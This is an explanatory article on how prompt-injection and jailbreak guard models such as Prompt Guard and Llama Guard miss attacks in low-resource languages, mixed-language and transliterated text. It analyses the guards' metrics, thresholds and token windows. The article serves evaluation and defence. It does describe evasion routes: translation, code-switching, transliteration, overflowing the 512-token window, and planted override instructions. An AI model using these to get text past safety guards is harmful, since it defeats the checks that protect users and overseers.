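# How guard models for prompt injection and jailbreaks miss attacks in low-resource languages, mixed languages and transliterated text

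## What guard models do and why the language of a text matters

A guard model is a classifier that labels text going into or out of a large language model as acceptable or not. Companies that build chatbots and AI agents use guards because users keep finding wordings that get past a model's own training to refuse, and because an agent that opens web pages and emails will eventually read instructions written by a stranger. Developers train guards mostly on labelled examples in English, so a guard that catches an attack in English may miss it in Swahili, in a sentence that mixes two languages, or in Tamil spelled with Latin letters.

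In the simplest arrangement, the guard sits in front of the main model. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) is a classifier small enough to run before every call to a language model, and the application drops or holds back whatever it flags. Other guards also check the model's output. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with two sets of instructions, one for judging the user's messages and one for the assistant's replies. Agents need more checkpoints. *MAS-Guard* (2026) separately checks the user's message, text that a tool brings back and the action the agent proposes to take, and each check either allows or blocks. A miss at any of these points does not by itself make an attack succeed because, as Meta points out, the attacker has to get past both the guard and the model behind it.

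### Overrides and harmful subject matter

An injection detector such as Prompt Guard checks text for attempts to override a model's instructions, whatever the subject, while a content-safety guard such as Llama Guard checks for harmful content that falls into listed categories.

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in material the model reads, such as a web page or email. Meta's example is a line on a website asking the model to recommend one product over all others. This line falls under none of the original Llama Guard's six categories (violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, criminal planning). Llama Guard would therefore be correct to label it safe, but an injection detector that did the same would have missed an attack. A user who asks outright how to rob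 a house, on the other hand, is making a request that falls under criminal planning but doesn't try to override any instructions.

Scores for the two kinds of guard therefore measure different things, and an average over both has no clear meaning. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems on each task separately. PIGuard, a dedicated injection detector, caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while general-purpose language models caught at most 69.2% of injections. The researchers had prompted those models to look for harm, and they acknowledge that a prompt about injection might narrow the difference.

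Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. They fall between the two because they usually combine a harmful request with a manipulative wrapper. Waibl and colleagues labelled a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. Under that rule, the commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. A team that treats any explicit override attempt as an attack would count many of those false alarms as correct detections. By contrast, *JavelinGuard* (2025) criticizes guards that treat harmful content in itself as a jailbreak.

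### From text to score

Most small guards are encoders, models that turn a text into numbers without writing any text of their own. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, set out the steps for their jailbreak detector, MLJailDe. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary: a common word may be one token, a rare word several. The tokenizer also puts a special marker at the front. The encoder then computes a list of numbers for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and the detector keeps the list that belongs to the marker as a summary of the whole text. This summary is the vector *h*, 768 numbers long. A last layer multiplies it by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

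score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The application flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. In the sample code for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a direct command to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. The model takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel.

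A generative guard is a language model that writes its verdict. Llama Guard receives an instruction, the list of forbidden categories, the conversation and a description of the output format. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", adds a line naming the categories. Inan and colleagues also derive a score from the probability that the model gives to its first token. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses "Yes" and "No" instead and adds up the probabilities of their spelling variants. An operator who has only the written verdict cannot adjust the threshold, which *TWGuard* (2026) notes is fixed. If the guard writes the more likely of two words, that threshold is in effect one half.

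### Low-resource, mixed and transliterated

A low-resource language has little digital text or little labelled data for training. A language with a large presence on the web may still have hardly any labelled attacks. Studies also classify languages differently. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses a published taxonomy that sorts languages into numbered classes, and treats classes 0 to 2 as lower-resourced. It counts Hindi as high-resource, while *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists Hindi among the lower-resource languages. Jiang and colleagues call ten languages low-resource, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili, but give no cut-off. An average "for low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages in different studies.

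Code-switching is using two or more languages in one text, which bilingual people do all the time in chat. Transliteration is writing a language in a script other than its usual one, such as Tamil in Latin letters. Both are ordinary habits, but they can also be used to get around a filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists both as known failure patterns in its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), along with plain translation and non-English instructions hidden in documents. According to the brief, most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum also considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the underlying model, the classifiers around it, or both.

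### How English training carries over

A guard can detect attacks in a language even if its training data included no labelled attacks in that language. A multilingual encoder first learns from unlabelled text in many languages, using the same weights for all of them, and tends to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Training it as a guard on labelled English examples then determines which region of the vector space counts as an attack. If the vector for a Swahili version of an attack falls in that region, the text also gets a high score. Meta built Prompt Guard on mDeBERTa, the multilingual version of the DeBERTa encoder, and reports a significant gain over DeBERTa on its multilingual tests.

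Skill that a model learns from English data transfers only partly to other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied decision models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. These are language models that return a probability for each option of a fixed question, and developers use them in guards, among other things. In 81 controlled training runs, skill learned from English data carried over to Tamil, and a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses but did not eliminate them.

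It can break at the very first step, where the tokenizer cuts up the text. Mehta and colleagues ran the same texts in 111 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model. Odia needed about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters, and Hindi more than four times as many. Tokenizers build their vocabulary from frequent character sequences, and Latin script dominates the text they learn from; a poorly covered script falls apart into single bytes. Script predicted the fragmentation better than the amount of resources did. At Odia's ratio, a message of 100 English tokens would grow to about 1,000, which a guard with a 512-token window has to scan in pieces, and an injected instruction may straddle the cut. (Prompt Guard has a different tokenizer, so its ratios will differ.)

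It is less clear how much the fragments harm a guard's judgement. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites work showing that more tokens per word means worse performance on ordinary language tasks, but it only hypothesises a link to safety behaviour. Language models can also reassemble fragments. Mehta and colleagues traced the name "Layla", which is split into three tokens, and found that the model joined the first two in its first layer and had assembled the whole name by the fifth. A small encoder probably has less capacity to do this.

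Even when a text is tokenized well, its vector may not help a guard recognize an attack. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on English examples only and plotted the vectors for test prompts in 11 languages. In all four models, the prompts formed 11 separate clusters, one per language. A guard would need attacks from every language to lie together, away from harmless text. The plots reduce many dimensions to two, so the separation they show is suggestive rather than exact. Still, there is no particular reason to expect that a boundary between attacks and harmless prompts in the English cluster would also separate them in the Burmese one.

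The same weakness can produce false alarms. In an early design of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual guard, the developers translated only the harmful training examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

### Thresholds and the measures built on them

Even when the tokens are fine and the vectors fall on the right sides, every score in one language can come out a little low. With a threshold chosen on English scores, the guard will then miss attacks that it had correctly separated from harmless text. The table shows this with **invented numbers** for five attacks and five harmless texts, each in English and in a second language, with a threshold of 0.5.

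| Invented example | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the attacks | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 |
| Scores of the harmless texts | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Recall | 4 of 5 = 80% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| False-positive rate | 1 of 5 = 20% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| Precision | 4 of 5 = 80% | 2 of 2 = 100% |
| F1 | 80% | 57% |
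| AUC | 24 of 25 = 0.96 | 24 of 25 = 0.96 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the guard flags; some papers call it detection rate or defense success rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and is low if either one is low. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, and a guard that guesses at random gets 0.5. Five attacks and five harmless texts make 25 pairs, and in both columns only one pair is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96.

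The language gap is the difference between a guard's score in English and its score on matched texts in another language. Here the gap is 40 points by recall and zero by AUC, while precision is higher in the second language. Lowering the threshold for the second language to 0.2 gives exactly the English result of four attacks caught and one false alarm. If the guard had mixed up the order of attacks and harmless texts in that language, no threshold could have matched the English result, because each further attack caught would have brought more false alarms.

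Real classifiers show such shifts. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial classifiers on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, with a threshold of 0.9. One classifier chose the right category for a request for the time of day in three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Among requests that a classifier got right in both English and the other language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. These were everyday requests, not attacks, so the figures don't directly measure any guard's recall.

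Du and colleagues found that outside English, their models' confidence fell only about half as far as their accuracy, so a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil. The models' confidence scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.853 in Tamil compared with 0.895 in English. A new threshold can correct for the overconfidence but not for the weaker separation. With 200 labelled examples per language, the researchers could bring accuracy back to 94.7%, but at 95% accuracy the models could decide only 60% of Tamil cases on their own, compared with 85% of English cases.

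Separate thresholds also have a practical problem. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting them per language and never on pooled data, but acknowledges that this relies on language-identification software, which is itself weaker for low-resource languages. For a code-switched message, it is not obvious which threshold should apply.

A guard with a high AUC can still be unusable, because operators can tolerate few false alarms. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, allowed at most 1% false positives. They report that detectors with similar AUCs can have very different recall under that limit. On Chinese translations of one test set, recall was 21.6% with one text-embedding model and 4.8% with another. The card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives recall at 1% false positives for English but only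 AUC for the multilingual test, so readers can't tell how many attacks in that test the guard would catch under the same limit.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are in the test set. If the invented English guard, with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, checks 10,000 texts of which 100 are attacks, it flags 80 attacks and 1,980 harmless texts. Its precision falls from 80% to about 4%, although the guard has not changed. Attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the protected model do what the attacker wants, similarly depends on which attacks are counted. After filtering, Alanova and colleagues compute it only over the attacks that got through, so the rate can rise while the number of successful attacks falls.

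## What developers say about the languages their guards cover

A guard returns a verdict on text in any language, because a classifier labels whatever string it receives. A developer who lists a language as supported is telling customers that the guard is meant to work in it. Meta has published test scores even for some languages that it does not support. Meta's papers and model cards (the documentation that a developer publishes with a model) show how its two families of downloadable guards, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, went from English alone to eight languages. Several of the cards circulate as copies that other people have uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but the figures in them are Meta's.

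### Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Meta's red team, who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses, labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, and the researchers trained the guard on three quarters of them. All of these examples were in English, as was most of the text Llama 2 had learned from, so the researchers gave no guarantee for other languages.

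The Llama Team's card for Llama Guard 2, in *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* (2024), does not list supported languages. For this version, Meta switched to the newer Llama 3 8B and raised the number of harm categories from six to eleven. The new training examples described in the card are hard cases in which rewriting the policy changes a text's label from safe to unsafe, or the reverse.

Meta first published a language list with Llama Guard 3, which it built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, names English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta kept the first guard's English data and added conversations in other languages, some from people and some synthetic. It also collected harmless multilingual prompts that language models tend to refuse, to teach the guard not to flag them. The card gives no example counts by language. According to *The Llama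 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models this guard protects, Llama 3 itself labelled many of the responses. User prompts were harder than responses for both people and models to label, and the human labels were slightly better, especially in borderline cases.

Llama Guard 3 also comes in a smaller version built on Llama 3.2 1B, and 1B-INT4, a compressed form of that version for phones. Both support the same eight languages. The table gives F1 and, after the slash, the false-positive rate on Meta's internal tests. The figures for the two smaller models come from project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 3 1B*, a copy of Meta's model card.

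| Language | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | 1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.877 / 8.1% | 0.939 / 4.0% | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.904 / 8.4% |
| French | 0.911 / 1.2% | 0.943 / 3.6% | 0.939 / 1.2% | 0.873 / 7.2% |
| German | 0.795 / 6.2% | 0.877 / 3.2% | 0.845 / 3.6% | 0.835 / 14.5% |
| Hindi | 0.832 / 6.2% | 0.871 / 5.0% | 0.680 / 5.7% | 0.564 / 11.4% |
| Italian | 0.681 / 3.9% | 0.873 / 3.8% | 0.897 / 11.1% | 0.897 / 11.1% |
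| Portuguese | 0.845 / 3.2% | 0.860 / 6.0% | 0.763 / 11.4% | 0.830 / 10.9% |
| Spanish | 0.876 / 0.1% | 0.875 / 2.3% | 0.837 / 8.3% | 0.852 / 10.4% |
| Thai | 0.822 / 7.8% | 0.834 / 3.0% | 0.749 / 7.8% | 0.831 / 11.4% |
| Vietnamese (not supported) | – | 0.890 / 3.4% | 0.723 / 13.0% | 0.792 / 17.1% |
| Indonesian (not supported) | – | 0.915 / 4.8% | 0.875 / 8.3% | 0.833 / 12.1% |

Llama Guard 2, which had no stated support for Spanish, had the same F1 in Spanish as its successor. The new version improved most in Italian. Vietnamese and Indonesian are not on the list of supported languages, yet the 8B model scores higher in both than in any supported language except English and French. Meta evidently uses "support" to mean a commitment, and the list does not rank languages by how well the guard performs in them.

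It is tempting to subtract a language's F1 from the English one and call the result the language gap. For Llama Guard 2 and the 8B model, however, Meta computed the English figure on responses only and the others on prompts and responses together. Nor does the card indicate that the texts in different languages are translations of each other. A fairer comparison sits in a part of the same card that deals with something else, the effect of storing the model's weights at lower precision. There Meta separates the two tasks and pools the non-English languages:

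| Llama Guard 3 8B | Recall, English | Recall, other languages | False positives, English | False positives, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 94.3% | 89.9% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Model responses | 93.1% | 80.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The guard misses 6.9% of violating responses in English and 19.5% in the other languages, almost three times the rate. Its false-positive rate is slightly lower outside English, which would be expected if its scores in those languages are a little too low for the threshold. Meta could settle whether they are with a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, but it publishes one for this guard only in English. Running the guard at lower numerical precision reduces its recall on responses by 2.0 points outside English and 0.6 points in English.

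F1 is also a poor guide to how much a guard helps the model it protects. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta placed Llama Guard 3 on both the input and the output of its largest Llama 3 model. Violations fell by 86% in English, 77% in German, 71% in Hindi, 65% in Portuguese, 60% in Spanish, 59% in French, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. French, the guard's best language by F1, had only the sixth-largest reduction. English, which had the largest, also had the largest rise in false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), at 102% compared with 27% to 62% in the other languages. All these percentages are relative to the unguarded model's rate in the same language. If Llama 3 produced far fewer violations in Italian to begin with, a 48% cut there could leave fewer violations than an 86% cut in English.

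Shrinking the guard weakens it much more in some languages than in others. On the card, F1 falls between the 8B and the 1B model by 0.04 in English and hardly at all in French, but by 0.19 in Hindi and 0.17 in Vietnamese. The card gives the compressed model a Hindi F1 of only 0.564. It is hard to know how far to trust this number, because *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), Meta's paper on the compressed model, reports 0.782. For the uncompressed 1B model, the paper gives a Hindi F1 of 0.815 and the card gives 0.680. The two documents also disagree on German, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and the paper leaves out Thai. They agree on every score for the 8B model, so a change of test set seems an unlikely explanation, unless Meta carried the older scores over. The 1B model and its compressed form also have identical Italian scores on both measures, which could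 mean a small Italian test set or a copying error.

To compress the model, Fedorov and colleagues removed four of its 16 layers, narrowed the rest, stored the weights in four bits each and cut the output vocabulary to the 20 tokens needed for a verdict. The compressed model takes up 440 megabytes, about a seventh of the original. Their introduction says it has a better F1 and a better false-positive rate than the 1B model in English and in five of eight other languages. Their results only partly support this. The false-positive rate fell in English, but it stayed the same in two of the other languages and rose in six, including German, where it went from 6.0% to 13.5%.

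project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces the card for the newest version, which can also judge images. Meta made it by pruning Llama 4 Scout, a model that sends each token to one of several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, as well as through one shared block. Meta removed the alternatives and kept the shared block. It then trained the remaining 12 billion parameters on data from the Llama Guard 3 models plus new multilingual examples, some written by expert annotators and some translated from English. The supported languages for text are those of Llama Guard 3. For prompts that include images, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* asks developers to keep the text in English, for which Meta optimized the model, and makes them responsible for testing any other language.

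On model responses, Llama Guard 4's recall is 69% in English and averages 43% over the other seven languages, with false-positive rates of 11% and 3%. The card also lists the changes from Llama Guard 3 8B on the same test. From these, the older guard's recall works out at 65% in English and 45% in the other languages, so the gap grew from 20 to 26 points. Meta says the new guard matches or exceeds the old one's overall performance in English and multilingual text. This is true by F1, since the multilingual score stayed at 51%.

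On the earlier test, the same Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of 93.1% on English responses and 80.5% in other languages. Part of the drop may be because Meta now weights every harm category equally, and the new test texts may also be harder. Whatever the reason, recall figures from different Meta tests aren't comparable. The new card also gives less detail. It reports one average for seven languages, so a reader can't tell whether recall in Thai is close to 43% or far from it.

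### Prompt Guard

Meta built the first Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, on mDeBERTa because it wanted a model small enough to train or run without specialized hardware. mDeBERTa had also been pretrained on many languages. The "86M" in the guard's name refers only to the parameters that process text. The table that stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary has another 192 million, over two thirds of the total.

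This version labelled text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak. An injection contained out-of-place instructions to a language model, and a jailbreak was an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions or training. Meta advised developers to check users' messages for jailbreaks only, since users are supposed to give instructions, and to check web pages and other outside material for both.

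To test the guard in other languages, Meta machine-translated a set of English jailbreaks that came from a different source than the training data. On the English set, the guard caught 97.5% of attacks and flagged 3.9% of harmless texts. On the multilingual set, it caught 91.5% and flagged 5.3%, and the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.959. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would further raise the false alarm rate, which was already higher than on the English set. Meta describes the set as covering eight additional languages, but English is one of the eight. If the average includes English attacks, the results for the other seven languages are probably a little worse.

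The lowest recall was 71.4%, for indirect injections, the attacks that matter most for agents. That test mixed English and other languages, and Meta did not report them separately. The model card and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* give the same recall and false-positive rate for the test, but the card gives an AUC of 0.966 and the paper gives 0.996, so one of the AUC figures is presumably a misprint.

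*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of a set of defences for AI agents that Meta uses in production. Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta found the old injection label too broad to be useful, according to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card. The guard now looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so a product recommendation planted on a website no longer counts as an attack. A test that counts such lines as attacks will find misses in every language, including English, and those misses are weak evidence about the language gap.

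Meta also changed the tokenizer, which now resists attacks that insert spaces or otherwise break words up. Such attacks give the classifier fragments instead of the words it was trained on. The card has no results on whether the change also helps with text that the tokenizer splits into fragments because its vocabulary covers the script poorly.

Meta also added a penalty during training that discourages the model from giving very confident answers on harmless prompts, and it credits this with the guard's much better recall at low false-positive rates. Prompts similar to known injections now reliably get the highest scores, even on unfamiliar data. Detecting an attack in a language with few known injections will then depend largely on whether the encoder represents it similarly to its English equivalents. The model card reports no tests of this for individual languages.

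Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. The 86M model again starts from mDeBERTa. The 22M model, which cuts computing time by about 75%, starts from DeBERTa-xsmall, which has no released version with multilingual pretraining. Meta tested both sizes in the eight languages but describes only the 86M model as trained on non-English attacks. It suggests the 22M model to developers it expects to handle only English text. The table gives the model card's results on a new, private jailbreak benchmark.

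| Guard | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual | Recall at 1% false positives, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 0.995 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 0.942 | 88.7% |

The first version's multilingual AUC is 0.983 in this table and 0.959 on the older test, so only figures within this table can be compared to measure progress. On the multilingual test, the share of attack–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 1.7% with the first version to 0.5% with the new 86M model, but rose to 5.8% with the 22M model. A developer who replaces Prompt Guard 1 with the smaller new model therefore gets a better guard in English and a worse one in other languages. Meta describes the smaller model's drawbacks as "minimal performance trade-offs", which is accurate only for the English results.

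The table has no multilingual recall, and the AUC gives only a lower bound on it. Suppose a guard's threshold lets it flag 1% of harmless texts, and it catches a share *r* of attacks. Every missed attack then scores lower than every harmless text in that top 1%. These pairs alone make up (1 − *r*) × 0.01 of all pairs, and they are all in the wrong order. Since the share of pairs in the wrong order is 1 − AUC (ignoring ties), it follows that

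*r* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / 0.01

For the 86M model's multilingual AUC of 0.995, the formula gives a minimum recall of 50%. The true figure may be far higher, as it is in English, where the formula gives a minimum of 80% and the model's recall is 97.5%. For the 22M model's AUC of 0.942, the formula gives a negative number, so the AUC sets no minimum for recall. Recall can be low in practice even when AUC is high. In English, Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.987 but a recall of 21.2% at 1% false positives.

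A combined score can also hide a weak language. If Meta's 0.995 is a simple average over eight languages, one of them could be at 0.96 with the rest perfect. Meta also publishes a recall figure, but the card doesn't state the threshold used to measure it. The sample code picks the higher-scoring of the two labels, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A developer who copies it doesn't know the recall or the false-positive rate at that threshold, in English or any other language.

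Prompt Guard 2 is still the latest version. In August 2026 Meta's documentation listed Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 as its guards, alongside much newer language models such as Muse Spark 1.2. LLM Reference's *Prompt Guard Models by AI at Meta*, a third-party catalogue page, likewise lists three Prompt Guard models, the first version and the two sizes of the second. The first version is still in circulation, even though Meta tells developers to migrate. Meta tags its language as English alone on its official Hugging Face page, which shows about 4.5 million downloads over an unstated period.

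### Which languages are missing

Meta keeps its test data for both families private for a good reason, since a developer who trains on public test texts will get inflated scores. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta also used test datasets distinct from those in training. But outsiders can't check how good the translations are, how many texts each language has or whether a native speaker would agree with the labels.

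Six of the eight languages in Meta's published scores are major European languages in Latin script. The other two are Thai and Hindi, and studies differ on how to classify Hindi's resource level. The scores include no low-resource languages such as Bengali, Tamil, Burmese or Swahili. Even on this favourable selection, Llama Guard 4's recall falls from 69% in English to 43% in the other languages, and languages with less data are unlikely to do better on the same test. Outside researchers have since tested these guards on many more languages.

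The cards also have no scores for code-switched or transliterated text. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's red team reports that mixing several languages in one prompt or conversation can easily draw more violating output from Llama 3 than using a single language. The team also found violations in lower-resource languages, but the model's answers there were often so poor that an attacker would gain little. Those poor answers were observed in 2024, and they become less reassuring as models improve in those languages.

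NVIDIA's content-safety guard, Nemotron Safety Guard, supports nine languages, according to the card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3*. Compared with Llama Guard 3, it adds Mandarin, Japanese and Arabic but lacks Italian and Portuguese. Both guards are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the lists must differ mainly because of which languages each company chose to train on and promise to support. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes a light form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small adjustments to two sets of matrices in the model. Most of the guard's ability in any language therefore still comes from Llama. It can process about 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with Prompt Guard's 512, so it rarely has to scan a message in pieces.

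| Guard | Base model | Languages the developer supports or recommends | Tests and limits stated by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Llama 2 7B | English | No guarantee for other languages |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | No list | Scores for eight languages, published with Llama Guard 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B and 1B | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 1B | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | Scores for these eight, and for Vietnamese and Indonesian |
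| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | The same eight for text; English for text with images | English scores, and one average for the other seven |
| Prompt Guard 1 | mDeBERTa | No formal list; trained on English and non-English attacks | English scores, and one combined score for eight languages |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | mDeBERTa | No formal list; trained on English and non-English attacks | English and multilingual AUC; recall for English only |
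| Prompt Guard 2 22M | DeBERTa-xsmall | English | The same measures as the 86M model; weaker outside English |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | English, Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic, Thai | Accepts about 8,000 tokens |

These guards accept text in languages outside the third column, but their developers don't claim to support those languages. All of them return a label for Swahili text that looks exactly like a label for English text, with no sign that Swahili is unsupported. None of Meta's model cards describes a check that would detect an unsupported language and warn the operator, so an application that needs such a warning has to identify the language itself.

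## Tests on machine-translated attacks

Outside researchers can test a guard in a language its developer never tried, without collecting attacks in that language. They machine-translate labeled English prompts, run the guard on the originals and the translations, and compare the scores.

In this design every attack serves as its own control. Suppose a test has *n* attacks, of which the guard catches *b* only in English and *c* only in the translation. The language gap in recall is then

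gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Attacks that the guard catches in both versions, or misses in both, do not affect the gap between the two scores. Unusually hard attacks lower both scores but do not by themselves create a gap.

Besides changing the language, translation rewords the prompt, usually changes the number of tokens and sometimes damages the attack. Researchers who test guard models this way also assume that the English label still fits the translation. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) checked this for 16 languages, none of them low-resource, by paying speakers to judge 50 texts per language and their English originals. The speakers often disagreed about whether a text was harmful, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the majority verdict on its original, with an agreement of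 0.94, so most of the doubt about the labels was already there in English.

### Prompt Guard 2 in 11 languages

In June 2026 Jiang and colleagues published a test of Prompt Guard 2 86M, which they used as a baseline for their own detector. They took 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in English from the public collection JailbreaksOverTime. They translated these with Google Translate into Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili, and checked the translations by hand. With the English originals, the test set had 330 attacks and 330 harmless prompts.

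Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 0.527 and a precision of 0.951. It therefore caught about 174 of the 330 attacks and missed about 156. Since 95.1% of the texts it flagged were attacks, it flagged about 183 texts in total, including about 9 harmless ones. The table gives the same calculation for other detectors in the test.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught (of 330) | Attacks missed | False alarms (of 330) |
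|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 52.7% | 95.1% | 174 | 156 | 9 |
| DeBERTa, trained on English prompts | 47.3% | 96.9% | 156 | 174 | 5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 28.5% | 95.0% | 94 | 236 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.5% | 80.2% | 312 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.4% | 88.7% | 305 | 25 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 91.6% | 329 | 1 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 85.5% | 330 | 0 | 56 |

OpenAI Moderation has low recall on jailbreaks partly because it was designed for content safety rather than jailbreak detection. The GPT and Claude models are general-purpose language models that the researchers asked to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 missed one attack in 330, so the attacks evidently remained recognizable after translation, at least to a large model. Speed is the main reason not to use such a model as the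 guard. On the researchers' setup, GPT-5 judged one prompt about every 14 seconds, while Prompt Guard judged more than six per second.

Prompt Guard did only slightly better than a DeBERTa encoder that the researchers had trained on 540 English prompts, even though Prompt Guard had multilingual pretraining and was trained on a large set of attacks in several languages. But the comparison favours DeBERTa because its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

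Prompt Guard's scores for these attacks may simply have been too low for the threshold, as in the invented example earlier, or the guard may have been unable to tell many of the attacks from harmless text. An AUC would help to separate the two explanations, but Jiang and colleagues don't report one. In either case, lowering the threshold would flag more harmless texts, and the guard already flags 2.7% of them. An operator who allows only 1% would have to raise the threshold and would catch fewer attacks.

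Prompt length may also have contributed to the misses. The researchers report an average of 1,526 tokens per item in their speed test, but Prompt Guard reads at most 512 at a time. They don't describe splitting longer prompts, as Meta advises. If the guard saw only the beginning of each one, truncation would account for some of the misses. Languages that need more tokens for the same text would lose more of it, and an operator could fix that part of the gap by splitting the prompts, without retraining the guard.

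Jiang and colleagues plot F1 for each language and report that the GPT and Claude models were stable across languages, while most other baselines did well in English and dropped significantly in the low-resource languages. Nearly all detectors did better in Javanese than in the other nine low-resource languages. The researchers suggest that the encoders were pretrained on more Javanese, or that Javanese resembles languages with more data. Latin script might also help, but Swahili, the only other language of the ten normally written in it, did not stand out in the same way.

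With 30 attacks per language, each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a language's recall. If the guard catches 15 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on similar attacks runs from about 33% to 67%. The 330 texts are the same 30 attacks in 11 versions, so an unrepresentative set of English prompts would affect the results for every language.

The overall recall limits what the low-resource average could be, because only 30 of the 330 attacks are in English. If Prompt Guard caught all 30 English attacks, it caught 144 of the 300 in other languages, or 48%, and the language gap is 52 points. If it caught only 15 in English, it caught 159 of the other 300, or 53%, and the gap is minus 3 points. Its recall in the ten low-resource languages was therefore about half in either case, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the English figure.

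### How many English attacks the same guard misses

On Meta's own benchmark, Prompt Guard 2 86M catches 97.5% of English jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found far lower recall on a collection of 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, mostly in English. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the model caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 37.3% of the indirect injections, but it caught all of the roughly 10,000 attempts to extract a secret password.

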